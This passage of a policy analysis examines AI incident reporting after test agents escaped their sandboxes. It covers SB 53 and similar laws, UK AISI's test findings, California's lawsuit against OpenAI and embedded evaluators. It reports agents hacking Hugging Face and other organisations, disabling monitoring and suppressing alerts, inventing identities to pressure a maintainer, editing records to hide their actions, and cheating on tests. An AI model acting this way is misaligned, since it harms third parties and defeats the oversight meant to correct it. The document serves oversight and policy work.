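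Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any reports had arrived through the state's new portal. He replied that his office was sharing information with OpenAI and Anthropic, but gave no number. After the summer's incidents, the office had briefed developers on their duties and begun writing procedures for responding to reports. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and that the state would probably learn more from the companies' voluntary accounts than through the law.

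In this case she was probably right. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents were responsible, so a report would have been due by August 4, two weeks after the company had disclosed this publicly. A short and plain statement would have added nothing to that disclosure. Reports about the earlier warning signs could have been more valuable. In late May, OpenAI staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission. If California had required a report on that within 15 days, the state would have known by mid-June, about a month before the attack. A report on the June 27 alert might not have arrived until July 12, when the attack was already under way. Even with the earlier report, the office probably could not have prevented anything, because the reporting section gives it no power to halt a test.

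Public disclosure of the OpenAI incident led another developer to check its own tests, which a confidential report could not have done unless officials passed it on. Anthropic's witness told the committee that, because of the incident, her company had searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which a test environment had been connected to the internet by mistake and Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of real organisations. She added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with such models but does not require it.

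Wiener told Mission Local he believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress. But OpenAI's leaders, who opposed the bill, have called for a stronger SB 53 since the attack.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena, so the doubts about the Hugging Face attack would arise under all three laws. New York's law does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The more important differences are in the rules surrounding reports. Illinois, for example, also requires audits. Arnold and Llerena also criticise provisions in some state laws that stop officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models.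 They single out Illinois, where a state agency could be barred from passing on a finding important to national security.

OpenAI did notify the European Union, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published by the research organisation GovAI on September 18, 2026. This does not prove that EU law required the notification, since a company may notify a regulator out of caution. The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, an exception METR quotes in its guide. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack. If OpenAI's unreleased research model had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that the EU's rules did not cover that model.

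European officials therefore heard from OpenAI about an attack that California did not require it to report. But GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share lessons routinely with the rest of the industry. The public also did not learn of the attack through these rules. According to GovAI, people learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators.

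Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to share information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. They would like the United States to arrange such an agreement, through which American officials might eventually get information about American companies.

### A broader duty

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, recommends that lawmakers expand mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) likewise defines an incident broadly enough to include near misses. Under a duty that broad, OpenAI would probably have had to report what it saw in May, and it could not have avoided reporting on the grounds that no one was injured or that the model was for research.

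Kara also wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's agreement, so OpenAI could limit what they investigated. A legal duty could take that power away from the developer, provided that the law let someone else decide what to investigate.

Two of his recommendations concern evidence. The first would require developers to preserve specified data. The gaps in the records that METR and Redwood first received show why this matters. MLex (2026) reported that in early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird directed OpenAI, in a letter to its chief executive, to preserve all materials relating to the attack. But a letter sent after an attack cannot recover what a company has already deleted, and it binds only the company that receives it. A general rule would apply before anyone knew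 which records would matter.

Kara also proposes more reliable attribution, a way of telling whose agent did something. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI's staff connected it to their own test. With better attribution, Hugging Face could have telephoned OpenAI during the attack. This may be the hardest of Kara's proposals to implement, because an agent that is good at hacking may also be good at removing whatever identifies it.

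Finally, he would require developers to make plans to fix the failures they report, with someone checking that they carry out the plans and pass the lessons to other companies. SB 53's reporting section contains nothing like this. (He also proposes trying out safe harbours, which would reduce the penalties for those who report early and candidly.)

### What broader reporting would cost

The most immediate problem is the number of reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding, from before the attack, that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. Many of those attempts could conceivably have led to harm. If each counted as a near miss, developers would file thousands of reports, and a small state office would have to find the few that mattered. A developer could also hide a serious incident by reporting it promptly among hundreds of trivial ones.

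Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena describe a law under which a company must report only what its risk assessments find, with no minimum standard for those assessments. The company can then reduce its obligations by doing fewer or weaker assessments. They suggest that lawmakers set minimum requirements and let companies aggregate and anonymise some reports, so that companies don't suffer for searching carefully.

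An attacker can learn from a useful account of how agents escaped from a test environment, at least until the developer and everyone else with the same software have repaired the flaw. SB 53 mostly avoids this danger by collecting very little information. The records and investigations that Kara wants would give the state much more to protect. The Frontier Model Forum represents the large developers, and its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* calls for timely notification of "actionable information to the right sets of actors". This is sensible for a software flaw, since the firms that can fix it need the technical details and almost nobody else does. If applied to all incidents, it would leave the public with very little information, and the Forum's members have commercial reasons to prefer that.

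Arnold and Llerena think lawmakers can limit most of these drawbacks. A few severe incidents would still need an immediate response, but developers could cover many others, including ones like the Hugging Face attack, in periodic reports. If an urgent report would interfere with stopping an attack, the developer could send a brief notice first and a fuller account later. Regulators would have the authority to add or drop categories of reportable incidents as people came to understand them. Developers would report an event if it was likely to change what the government or public believed about the risks, for example because it was unexpected or exposed a security failure.

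That test is sensible but vague, and a company deciding what to report would probably interpret it in its own favour. Specific triggers would be easier to enforce. A rule could require developers to report whenever one of their agents reaches the internet without permission, enters another organisation's systems or alters the record of its own actions. Anthropic's search found three intrusions in about 141,000 logs, which is some reason to think that the most serious of these triggers would not produce too many reports to handle. The others might produce many more, and nobody outside the companies knows how many. The risk of too many reports is a good reason to choose the categories carefully, but a weaker reason to keep California's present threshold, which produced no mandatory report on the most widely discussed AI incident of the year.

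### The British institute's tests

A government that tests models itself does not have to wait for a developer's report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures what frontier models can do, including how well they could carry out a cyberattack. On August 4, 2026, it disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second outside tester disclosed further cases the same day.

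AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data. AISI ran seven models on the ranges a total of 122 times. On July 28, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert and then reviewed the records.

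| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into the open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent people files containing harmful code and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged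 that in several cases only an alert human had prevented it.

### How the test differed from normal use

AISI had deliberately made two choices that an ordinary customer could not reproduce. It gave the agents open access to the internet, so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, because a test with the filters on measures the filters as well as the model. Both choices were common in such tests. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these agents did not break out of a sandbox, since AISI had already let them onto the internet.

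AISI also set up the task wrongly in a number of runs, so that success appeared to require going beyond the agent's instructions. Impossible exercises had probably contributed to the Hugging Face attack too. But the faulty set-up cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI had not told the agents to stay off real websites or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought that models with safety training needed those instructions.

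AISI also could not say with certainty when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and the evidence in its early analysis was mixed. The effect on a GitHub maintainer is the same either way, but an agent that thinks he is a character in an exercise is less alarming than one that knows he is real.

Because of these conditions, the results do not show that Mythos 5 would do the same for a paying customer. They are more relevant to laboratories, government testers and others who run powerful models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI ran its July tests under similar conditions, and the outcome was worse.

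### What the names told the public

AISI named the models, which California's annual summary will not do. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore ask about a specific product, and other testers knew which models needed closer supervision. Politicians could use the information too. An oversight letter to OpenAI, published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), cited the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the Hugging Face attack. An anonymised summary would have given no reason to send the letter to OpenAI rather than anyone else.

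Naming the models also lets readers compare their results, but those results cannot show how much the models differ in safety. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 21% of the Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left on GitHub, so the runs were not independent. The faulty instructions may also have affected some models more than others, and a more capable model may get further with unsanctioned actions simply because it is more able. AISI warned that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour would be in other settings. Its public summary does not name the five models that stayed within bounds, so their developers got no credit, and readers cannot tell whether those models were more careful or only less able.

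A mandatory report in California would probably not have revealed any of this. The agents hurt nobody, and they tried to deceive a volunteer on GitHub, whereas SB 53's fourth category applies to models that deceive their developer.

AISI was also reporting on itself. Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" during an evaluation. The institute had an interest in presenting the story as a discovery about models, and parts of its account read that way, such as its remark that it exists to uncover precisely this kind of behaviour. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* repeated the institute's description of the Mythos 5 sequence as its clearest example so far of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person. But AISI admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and that it had been too slow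 to reconsider open internet access as models improved. It promised tighter network controls and a review of past tests for similar behaviour.

### Publishing with the developers' consent

AISI says it can switch off a model's filters because it is a "trusted testing partner". That phrase suggests that its access depends on the developers' goodwill, at least for tests like this one. If so, Anthropic and OpenAI could respond to an unwelcome report by offering less access next time, and AISI would know this when deciding what to publish.

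The August report is some evidence that AISI can publish anyway. It came out a week after the discovery, named the two companies' models, and described the worst behaviour in detail. There is no public sign that either company reduced AISI's access in response, and AISI said it was continuing to investigate with both. At the hearing in California six days later, Anthropic's witness cited an earlier AISI evaluation as evidence that independent testing works. OpenAI's witness said his company had begun to share lessons from the Hugging Face attack with AISI and its American counterpart. Both witnesses were speaking to legislators who might regulate their companies, so they had good reason to sound cooperative.

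However, this disclosure was not a severe test of AISI's independence. The story might well have come out anyway, because the agents had left public traces and AISI had to contact GitHub and the people affected. The findings were also less damaging to the developers than they first appear, since each company could point out that a government had removed its model's safeguards, connected the model to the internet and failed to watch what happened.

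A harder test of AISI's independence would be a dangerous flaw that only AISI and the developer knew about, shortly before a profitable release. If AISI published the flaw over the developer's objections and still received the next model, that would be strong evidence of independence. Outsiders might never learn of the flaw if AISI stayed silent, so the absence of known suppression is weak evidence that there has been none. A developer could also retaliate without refusing access, by providing a model later or for fewer days, and it would be hard to show that this was punishment.

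AISI has asked for some outside scrutiny of its own conduct. It said in August that it intended to have METR independently review the incident, and that the two organisations were still working out the scope.

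## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In August 2026, a California official told legislators that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting. On November 16, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under two much older laws that are not specific to AI. In his press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

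AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the filing is 31 pages long. Bonta makes his allegations "based on information and belief", a standard legal phrase meaning he believes them but does not claim first-hand knowledge. IBTimes UK reported the day after the filing that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. Defendants in California courts normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal answer may not come before mid-December.

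### The claims and the remedies

In the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the People of the State of California sue the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit; OpenAI Group PBC, the commercial company; and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may name later.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. It says OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes that could contain the models. The state alleges that the company did not follow its own internal policies and continued despite evidence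 that its safeguards were too weak.

The second claim is public nuisance, which under California law means something that affects a community or a considerable number of people, such as polluted water. The state argues that escaped agents could endanger "any product or service that relies on a computer system or internet connection", and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. The claim looks difficult to prove because most of the harm it describes has not happened. Hugging Face found that the agents had read only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. A court would have to decide whether a risk to almost everyone is a public nuisance when the known damage affected far fewer people.

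Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, end the alleged nuisance, return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the misconduct. He also wants a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. If the court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations and held both companies liable, the penalty would be $400,000, which OpenAI could easily pay. If it counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading assurance, the penalty could be enormous. The orders about testing probably matter more. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) suggests that they could also put rival developers on notice.

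Bonta spends much of the complaint's introduction arguing that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. He says OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew its models could behave deceptively, yet it tested models without safeguards that it keeps on its public ones and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also rejects the term "rogue" AI and calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", treating the agents' conduct as the company's own.

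Removing safeguards during a test does not prove that OpenAI was careless, since Britain's AI Security Institute did the same to measure what models could do. The attack also surprised its victim, Hugging Face, whose chief executive, Clément Delangue, called it "very weird and unprecedented" in an August interview quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI could argue that it foresaw hacking by AI in general, but not that hundreds of its own agents would cooperate to hack another company. The warning signs from May and June are harder for OpenAI to explain, because by June 27 its staff knew that agents had set up a message board and still let the test continue.

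### How the state got its information

In September, Bonta announced a formal investigation into the attack. At a conference that month, he said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. On September 29, a public-interest law non-profit sued OpenAI over the attack in a California state court, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

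On September 30 the attorney general's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which allows the state to demand information before suing. The office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), describes an investigation of "incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI" and its models, which is broader than the Hugging Face attack alone. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* described California as one of several authorities making such demands. Alabama had issued a subpoena in August. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said at the time that the company looked forward to continuing to work with Bonta's office and would provide information about the attack and the company's response.

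Bonta sued 47 days after serving that subpoena. His complaint mentions "subpoenas", so his office evidently served at least one more. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state as saying that OpenAI provided "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" that described some incidents in general terms. The state accuses OpenAI of thwarting its investigation by refusing to give details of every incident the company knew about. The Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta's office has asked anyone with relevant information to get in touch.

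OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times, according to Myrow. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give many briefings while handing over few documents. The state cannot check a briefing without the records behind it. OpenAI had evidently counted its incidents, because it gave the state a total, and a list with a date and a target for each should not take months to prepare, though 47 days may be a short time to collect and review a large body of documents. The company may have had legal grounds for withholding such a list, such as the security of the organisations affected.

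According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It is unclear from the complaint's introduction whether OpenAI admitted this in response to a subpoena or in one of its briefings, which matters for judging what the subpoena achieved.

### Where the allegations came from

Most of the main factual allegations were public before the state sued.

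| Allegation | Who had made it public, and when |
|---|---|
| Agents broke into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face, July 16; OpenAI confirmed its role on July 21 |
| Hundreds of agents acted together | METR and Redwood Research, August 26 |
| OpenAI missed earlier signs that agents had escaped | OpenAI, August 26 |
| Agents gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI, August 26 |
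| An agent escaped during a training run on September 20 and used an outside chatbot | OpenAI, September |
| Agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI, October |
| Agents entered code databases, websites and foreign government databases | OpenAI and outside researchers, after July |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times | The state, November 16 |
| OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public or redacted material | The state, November 16 |

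California appears to have gathered the incidents at code databases, websites and government databases rather than discovered them itself. According to the complaint, "OpenAI and third parties" identified such attacks, and KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) likewise reports that outside researchers and OpenAI found more incidents after July. International Business Times UK lists the code repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among the targets.

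The lawsuit also used OpenAI's research as evidence. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited the October finding about disabled monitoring and a study OpenAI published a month later, which found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These findings support Bonta's argument that OpenAI's promises of constant oversight were misleading.

The state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety and of breaking its internal policies. Outsiders cannot judge either accusation well without testimony or internal documents. KPBS reports that, after the attack, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its researchers considered important. That admission supports the charge of inadequate monitoring, but it does not establish that OpenAI broke its internal policies, because the monitoring its researchers considered important may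 not have been company policy.

The investigation that METR and Redwood published in August put the number of agents at about 1,200 on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The complaint's introduction refers only to "hundreds" of agents, but IBTimes UK and Rijo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents*, both report that the suit alleges about 700. The state probably took that number from the investigation, which came out nearly three months before the suit. If so, the complaint does not independently confirm the count.

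The complaint also simplifies how OpenAI discovered its role in the attack. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company realised it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's August report, its staff had already found stolen Hugging Face credentials when Hugging Face confirmed the connection. This was still a week after the attack ended, so the correction does little to help OpenAI's defence.

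### What the figure of 80 leaves out

In the complaint, the number 80 refers to times OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing. The attorney general's announcement, which The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes, uses the number less precisely, calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone, for example by reaching the internet without permission and reading a public web page.

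The total therefore doesn't show how severe the incidents were. It could include dozens of harmless web searches or dozens of break-ins. According to Myrow, OpenAI says it has not identified another incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, while the state points to an agent that hacked into an Australian government health-statistics portal in June. The complaint refers more generally to foreign government databases "storing sensitive health information". Neither description establishes that the agent read anyone's medical records, which would make the intrusion much more serious.

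The total also doesn't distinguish causes. An agent might escape because an engineer left a connection open by mistake, as happened in three of Anthropic's tests, or because it found and exploited an unknown flaw in a properly closed environment. Better configuration would prevent the first kind of escape but might not stop an agent that can find new flaws. Estimating OpenAI's future risk would require knowing how many of the 80 had each cause.

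Overlap between incidents is another problem with the total. OpenAI might count everything its agents did between late May and July 19, including the Hugging Face attack, as one long incident, as several, or as hundreds if it counted each agent separately. The public does not know which rule it used. The total also lacks a denominator. Eighty failures in a thousand test runs would be much more worrying than 80 in ten million, although even a low rate could be unacceptable if a single failure can do great damage.

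According to International Business Times UK, the complaint compares the 80 with the 27 loss-of-control incidents OpenAI had publicly reported by the time of the suit. If OpenAI and the state counted incidents the same way, the company had told the public about at most about a third of the 80. The gap would be smaller if some of OpenAI's public reports each covered several losses of control.

The business magazine Inc. Russia (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations about intrusions by its agents, most of which had not become public and some of which involved employees' personal data. Those notices may be the "few dozen external communications" that OpenAI gave the state in redacted form. If so, much of the gap between 27 and 80 would be incidents that OpenAI disclosed privately to the affected organisations. Private disclosure is considerably better than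 telling nobody, but it does not help other firms that the same kind of agent might attack.

### OpenAI's reply

Pusateri replied on the day of the suit that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack to understand why its models misbehave and to address it. He pointed to the company's detailed technical report, an independent report it had commissioned and published, its notices to affected organisations, and stronger safeguards across its research systems, according to an NBC Los Angeles story relayed by The Vanguard USA. The Associated Press adds that OpenAI had created a framework for identifying when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. Pusateri also objected that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI developer had found, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office on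 industry-wide standards.

The record supports much of this. OpenAI made damaging admissions in its technical report that it could have withheld. It also requested the outside investigation, although METR and Redwood published the results themselves. But that investigation cannot settle the state's main charge. Its terms excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and Bonta is suing over both. The investigators also did not test the new safeguards that Pusateri mentioned.

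The September 20 episode gives some idea of how those safeguards were working nearly ten weeks after the attack. According to International Business Times UK's account of the complaint, OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent had escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot, but the run did not stop automatically and continued for another two hours until human reviewers intervened. OpenAI can point to the quick detection as an improvement on July. The state can answer that detection does not protect anyone if an agent keeps running for two hours, especially since the agents in July went from one machine to broad control of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours.

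Plenty of evidence also suggests that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. KPBS notes that Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Johnson reports that METR and similar organisations told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. The Vanguard USA cites a claim by the AI company Cohere that an Alibaba model tried to send a file from inside a sandbox to a server in Beijing.

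This context does not excuse OpenAI and may help the state. If every major laboratory had identified the danger, OpenAI will have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen it. The complaint about unequal treatment is more reasonable as a point about policy, because an order against one developer would leave the others free to continue. But Bonta said in September that he was also looking at Anthropic, and California may have sued OpenAI first because OpenAI's agents carried out the most serious known attack. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, has opened an investigation of the whole industry, though Myrow warns that such investigations can take years.

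### Legal compulsion and earlier candour

California's investigation probably brought out OpenAI's figure of 80 losses of control, even if the subpoena did not. OpenAI gave the figure to an office that was investigating the company and could sue it. KPBS reports that the figure exceeded both what OpenAI had disclosed and what outside researchers had found. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI on a voluntary audit without producing a total.

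However, METR and Redwood gave no total because they had agreed to study one attack, not because they were unable to find it. They learned much more about that attack than the state seems to have learned about any incident by November. They could read the agents' reasoning and question OpenAI's researchers, while the state had a total, some briefings, and a few dozen redacted letters and similar documents. OpenAI had an obvious reason to be more open with METR and Redwood, since they had no power to punish it and it could redact their report. A broader audit might have produced the same total, but OpenAI would have had to agree to its scope.

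A less flattering interpretation is that the lawsuit depends on earlier candour and will discourage more of it. Without the August reports, the state would indeed have had little public evidence about the missed warnings or the number of agents. In the complaint, Bonta dismisses OpenAI's "self-serving statements" but uses the company's admissions throughout. Lawyers at other developers will surely notice that OpenAI's voluntary public admissions became allegations against it within three months.

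There is less evidence that legal pressure has made OpenAI say less. The company published six new incidents in mid-September, and by mid-November the state counted 27 in all. During the investigation, OpenAI also published the October finding that agents could disable monitoring and the November study on supervision. On the day of the suit, it announced agreements to let four outside assessors into the company. It may have done some of this to look cooperative under pressure. But the public evidence suggests that OpenAI disclosed more during the investigation, while resisting the state's demands for detail. The lawsuit could still change this, since anything OpenAI publishes now may become evidence at trial, but after a few weeks it is too early to tell.

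The suit could also affect what developers promise. Part of the unfair-competition claim concerns OpenAI's assurances about oversight, so a cautious company might make vaguer ones. Customers would then have fewer specific claims to compare with what auditors find. But the prospect of a penalty for a false assurance also gives developers a reason to check that their monitoring works before they advertise it.

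### What discovery and a trial could add

Daniel Ho, a professor of technology law at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could have two benefits. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and adopt other safeguards, and discovery could produce "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents and written answers from the other and question witnesses under oath. If a party refuses, a judge can order it to comply and punish it if it still does not.

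The state could use discovery to get the full list of incidents, including the model, target, date and cause of each. It could ask when OpenAI first learned about the June intrusion in Australia. If staff knew before July, the state could cite the intrusion as another warning sign when arguing that the company should have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. It could ask staff why they let the June 27 test continue, since OpenAI's technical report doesn't give their reasons. It could also seek OpenAI's comments on drafts of the METR and Redwood report, which would show how much the company influenced the published report's emphasis and tone.

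A trial would test these facts in ways that an audit normally does not. Each side could cross-examine the other's witnesses and experts, and OpenAI could publicly challenge the state's use of the figure of 80. But the lawyers would be trying to win on two specific legal claims, so they might spend months on what OpenAI promised its customers and very little time on why its training produced agents that followed strangers' instructions. Other developers might find the second question more useful. The answers could also arrive after OpenAI has replaced the models.

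Much of what the state obtains could stay out of public view even if the case proceeds. Parties do not usually publish the documents they exchange in discovery, and they often agree on a protective order that restricts who may read them. Documents generally become public when somebody files them with the court or uses them at trial, unless the judge seals them. OpenAI would have a good case for sealing technical details of the escapes and notices that might expose weaknesses at the organisations affected. OpenAI would find it harder to justify sealing a list of only the date, severity and general cause of each incident.

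A settlement could end the case before any of this happens. Myrow, who has covered several lawsuits against technology companies, says that court cases can reveal how such companies work unless they settle before trial. OpenAI would have more reason to settle as embarrassing documents came closer to public release. Bonta might accept because a settlement could bring new safeguards into force sooner than a trial and remove the risk of losing on an untested nuisance claim. The public would then probably see the new rules for OpenAI's testing but not the evidence that persuaded the company to accept them. Bonta could insist that OpenAI publish the list of incidents as a condition of settling, but he would have to concede something in return.

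## Outside assessors working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

While California was trying to get OpenAI's records through subpoenas, OpenAI was negotiating with outside evaluators over which records they could see. The talks followed two public promises. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace at which AI models improve. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the first step of his plan was for developers to host *embedded assessors*, outside evaluators who work inside a company for weeks or months with access to its internal systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same day to do the same. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised the assessors "employee-like access".

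Both companies also made promises about publication. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported. The contracts that followed gave some assessors much less editorial freedom.

### Anthropic's choice of Faculty

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published six days after Amodei's promise, named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will evaluate Anthropic's models, attack them to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

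Anthropic said that embedded evaluators in general could observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release, speak to employees, verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. It acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, but said in its announcement of this arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Until such funding exists, Anthropic plans to try different arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It was already discussing pilots that METR and other organisations would fund themselves.

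Anthropic said publicly in October that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, which Anthropic chose as an evaluator, only partly meets this standard. It is large enough that losing one client would not ruin it, and it is free to evaluate other developers. But it earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting the models.

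### The fight over publication

On October 13 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that the companies feared for their trade secrets, and in particular that an evaluator who had worked inside one laboratory might take that knowledge to a rival.

This fear is reasonable. A handful of companies compete to build the best models, they hire from the same small pool of specialists, and a training method that cost one of them a great deal to develop might be explained in a few sentences. But the precautions under discussion would have drawbacks. One was to have the laboratory's employees observe the embedded team, which would reveal the team's suspicions to the company before the team had finished checking them. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory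 from working at another at the same time. Few people can do this work, so this rule would leave some laboratories with weaker teams. It would also prevent anyone from comparing two companies' practices firsthand.

A person with knowledge of earlier dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property. One example is a model's architecture, the design of its internal structure, which rivals would like to know. If a new architecture let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, monitoring tools that read the written reasoning would catch less, and an assessor would need to know that.

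The talks then moved in the evaluators' favour, at least at Anthropic. A person familiar with the matter said the company had recently become more open, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a later Reuters story. On October 14 METR publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day. The timing doesn't show whether public pressure changed the company's position or the two sides were already close to agreement.

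### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact some of the material and they may challenge the redactions in public. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and access similar to an employee's.

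METR is in the top tier, and six of its employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with these six as they would with a colleague working on alignment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto what METR writes about Anthropic's risk level, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

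Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. To limit leaks further, METR has separated the team from the rest of the organisation, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. This protects Anthropic, but colleagues who try to check the team's conclusions will know no more than the public.

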